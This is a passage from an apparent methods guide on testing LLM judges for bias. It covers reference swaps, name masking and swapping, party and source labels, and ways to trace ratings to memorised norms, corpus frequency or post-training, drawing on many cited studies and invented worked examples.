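The test is fair only if the prompt makes clear what the judge should do when it thinks the reference is wrong. The standard prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* called the reference the "gold target" and asked whether the answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted, without mentioning that the target might be false. A judge could reasonably read "incorrect" as "untrue", especially when the target names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. The version that told GPT-4o to use only the target removed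 this ambiguity and reduced the SciQ gap from 48.7 to 34.1. Unclear wording therefore explains some of GPT-4o's failure, but most of the gap remained.

A clearer instruction would be to decide whether the answer *matches* the reference, even if the judge believes the reference is wrong. The prompt can include a separate field for doubts about the reference, so that the judge can report an error without changing its verdict. The wording must be identical in all four cells, because a warning that appeared only with the swapped references would reveal which ones are false.

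The tester can then run the same four cells with the opposite instruction, telling the judge that the reference may contain errors and that it should decide whether the answer is true. With the reference swapped to "Sydney", the judge should now approve "Canberra" and reject "Sydney". A judge that follows the prompt will therefore change both verdicts when the instruction changes. One that always requires an answer to match the reference and be true will reject both answers under either instruction, and one that accepts an answer meeting either condition will approve both.

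These tests need questions that the judge can answer, since otherwise the swapped reference doesn't conflict with what it knows. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The swapped references should include mistakes that could occur in a real answer key, such as an outdated figure or a flipped sign. A judge that rejects "Joyce John II" as the best goalkeeper may still follow a reference that names the wrong goalkeeper.

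## Hiding or changing the item's name

When a judge rates a speech by a well-known politician, the score may depend on the speech, on the politician's reputation, or on both. The same problem arises with companies, authors and other language models. The swapped-reference tests suggested that names matter, since judges resisted a false reference more strongly when it named someone famous. A tester can measure a name's effect on a rating by changing only the name.

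### Crossing names with content

The tester shows the judge each text in four versions:

- The *real name* version is what the judge would see in normal use.
- The *no name* version leaves the judge with only the text.
- The *invented name* has no reputation, so any difference from the no-name version comes from the presence of a name.
- *Another real name* brings a different reputation to the same text.

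Suppose a judge rates the prose of two opening chapters from 1 to 10. A famous novelist wrote chapter A and a little-known one wrote chapter B. These are invented ratings for every combination of chapter and author name.

| | No name | Invented name | Little-known novelist | Famous novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Chapter B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In normal use the judge would see each chapter with its real author's name, and chapter A would win by 8 to 5. But when both chapters carry the same author's name, whichever name it is, chapter A scores only one point higher than chapter B, so the other two points of its lead come from the name.

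Write $y_{AF}$ for the rating of chapter A under the famous name, $y_{BL}$ for chapter B under the little-known name, and so on. Then

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{AF}-y_{BF})+(y_{AL}-y_{BL})\big], \qquad \text{name} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{AF}-y_{AL})+(y_{BF}-y_{BL})\big]$$

The two parts always add up to the gap seen in normal use, $y_{AF}-y_{BL}$. Here they are 1 and 2.

The invented name matters because this judge takes off a point for any name. That penalty makes the little-known novelist seem to have a bad reputation when their rating is compared with the one given without a name. An invented name gets the same penalty, so comparing against it shows no effect from the little-known novelist's reputation and raises the famous novelist's advantage from one point to two.

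The name can also change how much the judge's ratings differ between the chapters. If the famous name raised both chapters to 9, the judge would no longer rate chapter A higher under that name, although it does under the others. This is an interaction between name and content, and it would make the judge useless for choosing the best of the famous novelist's chapters.

Invented names can still suggest a nationality or a gender, so they are not perfectly neutral. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which swapped politicians' names within the same sentences, found that non-Western invented names introduced a slight negative bias in some cases. It is safer to use several invented names that match the real ones in gender and country.

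### Look-ahead bias and distraction

In finance, the method goes back to Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). Researchers often test trading strategies on old news, but a language model may have read about what happened next. Glasserman and Lin distinguish two ways a model's prior knowledge can affect its ratings. *Look-ahead bias* means the model knows the specific events that followed the news. *Distraction* means its general knowledge of the company interferes with its reading of the text.

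Their example is a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. A model with look-ahead bias might call it bad news because its training data showed that the results were poor. A distracted model might call it good news because Google generally did well that year.

They had GPT-3.5 rate headlines as good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price. They then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for a day. They used two sets of headlines. One had 129,431 headlines from the web about 6,723 companies, and the other had 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 large companies. In a second run, they replaced each company's name, and any products that would identify it, such as Xbox, with "Blahblahblah".

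The table shows the average daily return in hundredths of a percentage point, before and after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Real name | Masked name | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, before | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, after | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

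(The paper's text gives the second difference as 4.37, which is the gap between the standard deviations. The gap between the averages is 3.10.)

Knowing the future should only help, so Glasserman and Lin had expected the real names to do better in the earlier period. Let $L$ be the gain from look-ahead bias and $D$ the effect of distraction. For the web headlines,

$$L + D = 25.08 - 30.97 = -5.89$$

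Since $L$ can't be negative, $D$ must be −5.89 or lower. Distraction was therefore harmful and had the larger effect. But the comparison gives only the sum of $L$ and $D$, so the look-ahead bias could be zero or substantial.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Only one of the four differences is significant at the usual 5% level. In the earlier Thomson Reuters headlines, GPT-3.5's "good" and "bad" ratings were right about 51% of the time with real names and about 50% with masked ones. Masking does better in the daily portfolios, which weight headlines differently, and in a regression of returns on the scores, but not in a simple count of correct ratings.

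### What masking takes away

The main objection to hiding the name is that a fair reader would use it too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company. Once a program has masked the name and the number, the two announcements are identical.

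The test used 2,488 transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. For each one, GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes.

The researchers masked the transcripts in two ways. A simple program replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. In the second method, a language model masked the text and reworded it if another model could still identify the company or the date. The researchers also ran the simple program with one kind of detail left unmasked. The table shows how many percentage points the downgrade rate rose when the model's score rose by one standard deviation. A larger number means the score was more informative.

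| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Masked, numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Masked, people and organisations kept | 5.8 |
| Masked, places kept | 4.9 |
| Fully masked by the program | 4.7 |
| Masked and reworded by a model | 4.9 |

When a regression included both the original score and a masked score, the masked score added no detectable information. Look-ahead bias can't explain the original score's advantage in this period, so masking must have removed useful information.

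To see what masking changed, Wu and colleagues had the model score ten credit-risk factors and quote a passage to support each score. With masked text, the model often quoted a different passage, and when it quoted the same one, it tended to rate the risk higher. They attribute about 59% of the lost predictive power to this second change.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the comparison on recent news headlines, and the original text again did better. Glasserman and Lin found the opposite for the earlier period, but Wu and colleagues used newer headlines, a newer model and much heavier masking. The simple program marked 19% of the words in the transcripts for replacement, so the experiment measures the effect of removing far more than a name.

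A changed rating after masking therefore does not prove bias. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, hiding the countries' identities lowered the judge's main scores by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for fictional countries and no change when the judge rescored the unmasked material. So the real countries' identities affected the scores. But *Poli-Bias* acknowledges that it can't tell whether masking kept the judge from applying a prejudice or from using relevant knowledge.

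Whether a name should affect a rating depends on the criterion. A novelist's fame is a good reason to expect high sales but a poor reason to praise the prose of a particular chapter. The tester can ask the model to rate both expected sales and prose under each name. If the famous name adds four points to expected sales and nothing to prose, the model is using prior knowledge where the prompt makes it relevant. If it adds four points to both, the prose rating shows a halo effect.

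### Masking less, swapping more

One reply to the objection is to hide only the details that cause concern. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, took 41,640 analyst reports from one brokerage and masked the company's name and the analyst's target share price, but kept the other forecasts. A Qwen model then answered ten questions about each report, on topics such as expected earnings and competition.

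The model's scores separated raised targets from lowered ones equally well whether the researchers masked both details, one of them or neither, with an AUC between 0.859 and 0.860 in all four conditions. Light masking evidently did little to reduce performance here, but Kim and Lim point out that the individual scores may still have changed. The masking was also incomplete. One masked report on Nvidia still mentioned the upcoming keynote at GTC, Nvidia's own conference.

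Another approach is to swap details instead of deleting them. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, use the example of a 2015 call by the chip maker AMD. Even without the company's name, the combination of "Financial Analyst Day", "May 6" and "New York" identifies it. Their method searches for a similar passage from another company and swaps some details of the same kind between the two, so AMD's event might now take place in Texas in late March.

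The text still reads naturally, and each date and place appears as often in the whole collection as before. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash became much worse at naming the companies. But the passages now contain false statements, which may not matter for a rating of tone but would for a rating of accuracy. The study did not test whether the models' ratings became fairer.

Whichever method the tester uses, it is worth asking the model to guess the hidden name. In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini still identified 66.88% of the companies after simple masking, but only 9.04% after masking and rewording. In *Poli-Bias*, one judge could name both countries in 45% of the active conflicts when only the country names were hidden, and in 10% when the researchers also hid capitals, leaders and well-known places.

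If the model can guess most of the names, an unchanged rating is weak evidence about the effect of reputation. But a model that can guess a name when asked does not necessarily use it when rating. Wu and colleagues' two kinds of masking produced almost equally informative scores, 4.7 and 4.9, although the model could identify the company seven times as often under the first as under the second. If it had been guessing the names and using them in its ratings, the first kind should have kept more of the original's advantage.

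Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the texts that masking changes most. With the original score $R$ and the masked score $A$ both standardised, and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the gap for one text is

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{A}{\rho} - R\right|$$

A tester can calculate the gap between the masked and unmasked scores without knowing the outcome. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well where the gap was large. But in another setting, a large gap could mean that masking removed a strong bias, so the tester should read those texts before deciding which score to trust.

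A more drastic option is to remove names from the training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on text with most names removed, which limits the facts it can learn about particular people and companies. About 10% to 13% of the mentions remained, and some descriptions identify their subject without a name.

### The same code from different models

A small 2026 experiment applied several of these controls to AI models reviewing code. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, chose between accepting a Python program immediately and testing it first. Each of the 63 programs had a correct version and a buggy one. Prompts for the same code differed only in a line naming the AI model that had submitted it. The controls omitted this line or replaced the model's name with a meaningless invented name, the label "an external assistant", or the name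 of a model released after the reviewer's training data ended.

The largest drop in gpt-oss-120b's probability of accepting the code, 0.20, came from the control label "an external assistant", which has no reputation. Every family of model names also made acceptance less likely, but the control result makes it much harder to interpret those drops as distrust of rival models.

Qwen3.6 reacted in the opposite direction when the prompt was in English. Names it recognised raised the probability of acceptance by 0.100 on average, but invented names raised it by 0.077, so only 0.023 of the average effect depended on knowing the name. One recognised name, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the probability by 0.189, well above the rise for invented names. With the instructions in Polish or Chinese, invented names slightly lowered the probability, so a result from one language may not hold in another.

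The Claude result also shows a limit of the post-cutoff control. Qwen3.6 could not have read reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after Qwen3.6's training cutoff, but it could have read about earlier Claude models and applied their reputation to the new one.

These averages combine correct and faulty programs, so they show whether a name made the reviewer more likely to accept code, but not whether it made the reviewer worse at telling good code from bad. To test that, the tester would measure how much more often the reviewer accepted the correct version than the faulty one under each name, then compare those differences across names.

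### Party and source labels

Tests for the effect of a name most often use political text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on people. They had four models label 200 statements about immigration, taken from Austrian election manifestos, as positive, neutral or negative towards it. Each statement appeared without a party label and with each of four party labels.

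The Green label raised the language models' share of "positive" verdicts by 13.9 percentage points, and the label of the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. The label of the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9. Human coders had reacted only to the Green and Freedom Party labels. With the same statistical model as the human study, the Green label's effect was 45.6 points for the language models and 22 for people. Because the estimate for the language models depends so much on the statistical method, a count of the verdicts that changed would be easier to interpret.

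Some of these changes may be reasonable. One statement calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which could describe many different policies. Knowing which party wrote it helps a reader work out which one the party intends.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoid this problem by using sentences that give enough information to determine the right label. One describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, so the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in such sentences across 16 open models and three languages, producing 1.9 billion data points.

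For each sentence, they calculated

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is the score with one name, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across all the names. Right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052, while left-wing and centrist ones averaged +0.040. Sweden averaged +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Larger models had stronger biases, but models with instruction training had weaker ones than those without it.

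This measure shows which names a model favours, but not how much they change its ratings. Suppose three names give scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on one sentence and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on another. The top name gets a $\delta$ of 1.22 both times, although the name barely changes the score in the first case and could change the verdict in the second. Measuring the size of the effect also requires the raw differences.

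The preferences also depended on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on detecting breaches of international law. A single reputation score for each name would have hidden this difference. Elbouanani and colleagues recognise this and treat the results for separate tasks as their main evidence.

A label can also lower a rating because it seems to conflict with the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. Each statement appeared without a source and with each of nine sources, including "a person", "a person from China" and the names of several AI models. Without a source, average agreement was mostly above 90%.

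Labeling the source as Chinese reduced DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 percentage points overall and by 24.43 points on international politics, where Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The model was reacting to a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion, rather than showing a general distrust of Chinese sources. The prompt still gave it no good reason to change its view of the argument.

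Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had mostly small or older models vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions. They attributed each motion to every party in turn and calculated

$$\text{bias index} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_{\text{party},i} - R_{\text{no party},i}\big)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. Most models became less supportive when a motion seemed to come from a right-wing party, and GPT-4o-mini did so strongly in all three countries. Mistral-7B, however, turned against motions from nearly every Norwegian party, which may be a reaction to seeing any party at all. The index also hides changes that cancel out. If a label turns ten votes from for to against and another ten from against to for, the index is zero.

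In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of the crossed design. They collected 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. The model gpt-oss-20b played 791 fictional characters and gave each character's reaction to posts shown without an author and under each leader's name. Rejection counted as −1, a neutral reaction as 0 and support as 1. The table shows how each name changed the average reaction compared with no name.

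| Characters | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.191 |
| Left-wing | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Right-wing | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Sánchez and Feijóo have equal averages, but the two sides reacted to them in opposite ways. Here the name is a legitimate reason for the model to change its answer, because the prompt asked it to play a character and real voters care who is speaking.

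Before the experiment, Yeste and colleagues confirmed that the model recognised all three leaders but not two invented names. They didn't use the invented names as labels on the posts, though, so adding any name could have caused the general drop of about 0.1. The comparisons between leaders don't have this problem.

Their results also show that swapping names is risky when a text fits only one author. A post defending the government makes little sense under an opposition leader's name. Depending on how the researchers had described the characters to the model, support dropped by between 0.07 and 0.09 when the label was the true author, and by 0.15 or 0.23 when it was clearly implausible. These groups contained different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to choose texts that any of the named people could have written.

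The content of the posts mattered much more than the author's name. When no author was named, the model's average reaction was 0.47 to Sánchez's posts and −0.35 to Abascal's. That gap of 0.82 is about nine times the difference between the effects of their names. Reputation may still explain some of the gap, since the model could have recognised Abascal from his opinions. Asking the model to guess who wrote the unlabelled posts would have shown how often it could recognise the author, but Yeste and colleagues did not do this.

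## Tracing ratings to the training data

The tests described so far can show that a rating does not depend on the scenario, the criterion or a name, but they can't show where the rating came from. To trace its source, the tester needs evidence about the model's training.

The source of a rating determines what to do next. If a judge is repeating a score it memorised, using new items will solve the problem. But if later training biased it toward a certain kind of item, its ratings of new items of that kind will be biased too.

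Four sources of a rating are worth separating, using the word "knife" as an example item. A *base model* is the model after pretraining and before any later training.

| Source | How it could raise or lower the rating of "knife" | What the tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised published ratings | The model returns the average from a psychologist's table | Better agreement with people on published words than on new ones |
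| Corpus association | "Knife" often appears near "survival" | High ratings for any word that appears near "survival", useful or not |
| Familiar wording | "Knife" is a common word | Common words score higher on unrelated criteria |
| Preferences added after pretraining | Developers trained the model to be wary of weapons | A different rating from the base model |

Real knowledge about knives is a fifth source, and the hardest to tell from an association.

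Single words make a good test case because they have almost no content of their own, unlike essays, so the model has to draw on its training to rate them. Psychologists have also published average human ratings, called *norms*, for tens of thousands of words.

### What ten models share

The largest study of this kind is *Machine individuality*, in which Valentin Kriegmair and Dirk Wulff had ten open models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as concreteness, humour and how strongly people experience a word through smell. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which gave about 74.9 million ratings. They then divided up the variance as in a crossed design, but with models in place of prompts:

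$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'s rating that all the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s overall tendency to give high or low ratings, $\iota_{ij}$ is the part specific to that pairing of word and model, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise on run $k$.

On average, about half the variance in ratings depended on the word: 32.1% came from word effects common to all ten models, and 16.9% from word effects specific to each model. The other 51% was general lean and noise. The model-specific part ranged from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems.

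The model-specific part of the ratings followed a consistent pattern across scales. A model's unusual ratings on the other 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its unusual ratings on a given scale as another model's did. Something in each model's design or training produces this pattern, but the study can't show what.

The prompts contained a scale and a word but no scenario, so the 32.1% figure does not show whether a model would change its rating of "knife" if the scenario changed from a cold night to a need for cash. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the model-specific patterns would persist if the prompt supplied a context.

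### Did the models memorise the norms?

The shared part could in principle come from a shared memory of the published norms. Kriegmair and Wulff adapted their prompts from the original instructions to human raters, which would help a model recognise the source.

Memorized human ratings are unlikely to be the main explanation for the models' agreement, because the norms cover too few words. The models rated all 107,083 words on every scale, but the human norms for socialness (how far a word's meaning involves other people) cover only 8,387 of them, about 8%. For the other words, the models had no score from those norms to remember, yet socialness was one of the scales on which they agreed most.

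Valence is a similar case. The human raters picked the most and least positive word from sets of four, and the published scores run from 0 to 1. The models instead rated how positive and how negative each word was, on two scales from 0 to 3, so they could not have copied the published scores directly. Valence still had the smallest model-specific share of any scale.

If a model copied the norms, its ratings should also correlate with them at close to 1. The ten models' correlations, averaged over the scales, were between 0.48 and 0.67, and a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variance in the human scores unexplained. If a model had memorized the norms imperfectly, noise would lower its correlation, but averaging the five runs removes much of that noise.

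The arousal scale contains an accidental reversal test. The psychologists' instructions to raters defined 1 as excited and 9 as calm, but the psychologists later published the scores in the opposite direction. Kriegmair and Wulff used the original wording, so a model that copied the published scores would have rated in the wrong direction. The reported correlations are averages over all 14 scales, so they don't show the result for arousal alone. Arousal had the second-largest model-specific share, 22.6%, which could mean that some models followed the stated direction and others did not.

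Other studies also count against wholesale copying. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, compared eight models with two public sets of norms. The models matched people much better on the Glasgow norms, which cover qualities such as concreteness and familiarity, than on the Lancaster norms, which cover the senses. On a scale from 0 to 5 for taste, people gave "lemon" 4.45, GPT-4o gave it 4.49 and Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. Conde and colleagues suggest that models do badly on sensory ratings because they have no bodies. Whatever the reason, copying public tables would not explain why the models matched one table so much better than the other. GPT-4o's close match on "lemon" isn't evidence of copying either, since anyone who knows what a lemon is would give it a high score.

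In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' memorability ratings for words and sentences did not correlate with human norms. Training on a few hundred examples generally brought the study's various ratings into line with people's.

A model may still remember the scores of some words. Researchers can test this directly by comparing how well it agrees with people on words with published ratings and on words that nobody had rated before. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend that researchers collect the new ratings themselves, because nobody can have trained a model on them. The two sets should contain equally common words, since unrated words tend to be rarer and a model may rate rare words badly simply because it knows less about them.

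### Asking the model to recite

A *continuation probe* tests for memorised text. The tester gives the model the start of a document and checks whether the model's continuation matches the real one more closely than expected by chance.

Sunkavalli used this method to check the essays in the audit of 12 judges, since one set had been public since 2012. The judges received the first 150 words of up to 50 essays from each of the two collections and continued them at a temperature of zero. For comparison, they also continued synthetic essays written after their training had ended. A judge counted as contaminated if its overlap with the real essays was more than three standard deviations above its overlap with the synthetic ones. None of the 22 combinations of judge and collection met this threshold. (The provider had withdrawn the twelfth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before the check.)

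Sunkavalli takes this to mean only that the probe detected no word-for-word memorisation. A model may have learned the gist of an essay without being able to recite it, and later training may have made it less willing to recite. Also, if a model had memorised one essay in every 100, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. Most importantly, the probe tests for memorisation of an essay's text, but the concern is whether the model learned its score. A model could have learned that an essay is a well-known example of top-scoring work and still be unable to continue it.

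A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Han, Song and colleagues (*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory, and concluded that contamination was widespread. But their tasks differ greatly in how much memorization they require.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison level |
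|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in an item's missing key word (success rate) | 0.39 | 0.79 | none available |
| Say which trait an item measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Say what score each answer earns (error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing |

(The levels for guessing are for five traits and a five-point scale.)

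Asking a model to write out an item given only its number best isolates memory. The comparison level of 0.32 is the similarity between an item and a short definition of its trait, so the average model did no better than a generic description would, though GPT-5 clearly did. The near-perfect results for naming the trait are much weaker evidence of memory, because a reader who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that "is reserved" measures extraversion. Testing models on a newly written questionnaire in the same style would show how much of the 0.94 for naming traits comes from ordinary reading. GPT-5's recall of the items also doesn't show that it uses this memory when answering them. Han and colleagues leave that question to later work.

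For word norms, a tester can check for memorisation by asking the model for the exact published score, which good judgement alone can't supply. The Glasgow norms give the concreteness of "bid" as 3.42. A model might estimate 3.3 or 3.5 from the word's meaning, but it would match 3.42 only by luck unless it had memorised the figure. If its guesses fell evenly within 0.25 of the published score, they would match it to the hundredth about 2% of the time. A much higher rate on published words, but not on newly rated ones, would be good evidence of memorisation.

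### Items newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised the rating of something that appeared after its training data ended. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 user requests containing slang or events from after July 2024 and had 13 LLM judges decide whether each was safe. Explaining the new term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations also changed about twice as many verdicts on these requests as on a second set not written to include new terms. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts less often on requests whose words are common in web text.

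Alloula and colleagues see this as a sign that judges update only where their prior knowledge is weak. That is probably true, but it need not be a fault. Explaining a word the judge already knows adds no information, so even a judge that works well would keep the same verdict.

New items have their own weaknesses. Some judges reached an F1 score of up to 0.67 without any explanation, either because they had already seen the terms or because the rest of the request revealed the answer. Outsiders can't verify a developer's stated cutoff date. A new item rules out a memorised rating of that item, but the model may still apply what it has read about similar ones. The code-review experiment had the same limit.

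### Counting what the model read

For a few models, the developers have published all the training text, so a tester can search it for a table of norms. Finding the table proves that the model could have learned it, but not that it did. Finding nothing is fairly strong evidence against word-for-word copying, unless the text contains the table in a format that the search missed.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. One of them, OLMo-3.1-32B, was also among the ten models that rated words in Kriegmair and Wulff's study, so someone could check whether its training data included the norms.

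Mozafari and colleagues used their index to count mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The models then rated each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000, or chose the more popular of two. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the number of mentions, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| | All 2,000 | Least mentioned half | Most mentioned half |
|---|---|---|---|
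| Model's rating | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Model's choice between two | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

This is the clearest link so far between counts in a training corpus and a model's ratings. The overall correlations overstate its strength, however, because the researchers kept only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned of the names they sampled for each type, and leaving out the middle raises a correlation. Within each half, the link is much weaker.

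The paper also concludes that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Its correlations don't establish this, because they all compare a measure with the corpus counts, and none compares the models' judgements with the page views. How often people mention something is also a reasonable measure of its popularity, so a model that relies on it is following the prompt. It would be more worrying if the counts predicted ratings of usefulness or clarity.

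Substitutes for the real training corpus can mislead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.291 between how often names appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often they appear in Dolma, a training corpus.

### Association or knowledge

The number of times a word appears measures its familiarity, much as perplexity does for longer text. To measure an association, the tester counts how often two words appear *together* and compares this with chance:

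$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p(\text{knife, survival})}{p(\text{knife})\,p(\text{survival})}$$

Suppose "knife" appears in one passage in 1,000 and "survival" in one in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in about one passage in 2 million. If both actually appear in one in 200,000, the ratio is 10 and the association is the natural log of 10, about 2.3.

When the training text is secret, a tester can ask the model for word associations instead. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, asked three models for the first words they associated with each of 490 cues. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand". Mistral gave that answer 49% of the time, Llama 31% and Qwen 100%. People evidently share many of these associations, so human ratings may reflect them too.

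The tester can then fit a regression to the judge's ratings under one prompt:

$$\text{rating} = a + b\cdot(\text{human rating under this prompt}) + c\cdot(\text{corpus association of the item})$$

The coefficient $b$ is how many points the judge's rating rises for each extra point people give, among items with the same association. The coefficient $c$ is how much the judge's rating rises with the association, among items that people rate the same. A judge that follows the criterion as people do would have $b$ near 1 and $c$ near 0, while one that rates by association alone would have $b$ near 0 and a positive $c$.

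The main difficulty is that text associates knives with survival partly because knives help people survive. For most objects, the human rating and the association rise together, so we can't tell from the regression which one the judge used. Including objects for which the two differ solves this. Here is an invented example for the freezing night, with association coded as 1 for strong and 0 for weak.

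| | Human rating | Association with cold nights | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Bubble wrap | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Snow globe | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Novel | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two useful objects average 7.5 and the two useless ones 2.5, a difference of 5 points. People's ratings of them differ by 6 points, so $b$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. The two objects with a strong association average 6.5 and the others 3.5, so $c$ is 3. This judge largely follows usefulness, but adds three points for a wintry association. If the tester had used only the blanket and the novel, the judge would have seemed to agree with people.

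Even with varied items, a positive $c$ can appear when the judge uses no association at all. Human averages contain noise, so they measure an object's usefulness imperfectly. The association then carries some information about usefulness that the human average missed, and the regression gives it credit. Suppose a judge rates usefulness perfectly. If usefulness correlates with the association at $r$, the human averages have reliability $\rho$, and every variable has a standard deviation of 1, then

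$$c = \frac{r(1-\rho)}{1-\rho r^2}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the estimated effect is 0.24, although the true effect is zero. Using more raters raises the reliability $\rho$, and at $\rho = 0.9$ the false effect falls to 0.09. Choosing items so that $r$ is near zero removes it.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression of this type on questions with known answers. A model asked whether France or Brazil is larger might compare their areas, or it might pick France because France appears more often in its training text. These explanations are confounded here too, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). The regression predicted each model's choices from the ratio of the true values, the ratio of mentions so far in training, and a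 constant for any tendency to pick the name listed first or last.

They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at intervals during training. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, mention counts best predicted the model's choices in 15 of 18 tasks. These included 8 of the 9 tasks that asked for the *smaller* of two values, where picking the more-mentioned name is usually wrong. Partial knowledge of the answers can't explain that, so reversing the question separated the effects of frequency and knowledge here. When comparing countries by area, the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models later relied mainly on the true values. The two smaller models never did and mostly chose by position in the prompt.

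### Changing the training text

Correlations between ratings and a corpus can't prove that the corpus caused the ratings. Showing that requires changing the text and training a model on the changed version.

Chan and colleagues did so with models of 163 million parameters. When they selected text so that every country appeared about equally often, the models' early tendency to choose the more-mentioned country became much weaker, and they learned to compare areas sooner. The researchers acknowledge that selecting text this way also changes its topics. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) avoided this problem by using 50 pairs of fictional people. It continued training models on text that linked each institution more often with one person in a pair than with the other. In the test, both people fitted the description equally well apart from the institution, and the models favoured the person they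 had seen with it more often. Each pair had two institutions, one linked more often with each person, so a preference for one of the names would cancel out.

These experiments show that exposure can cause a preference. They used small models or extra training on invented facts, so they don't show how much exposure affects a large model's rating of a real knife.

### Before and after later training

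To test whether a preference came from later training, a tester can give the same items to the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) did this for biases such as adopting an answer the user suggests. In four of five model families, the base model changed its answer only about 0.2% to 4% as often as the finished model. The exception was Qwen. According to the paper, earlier finished Qwen models had helped to filter and write its pretraining data. A base model may therefore already show some effects of later training.

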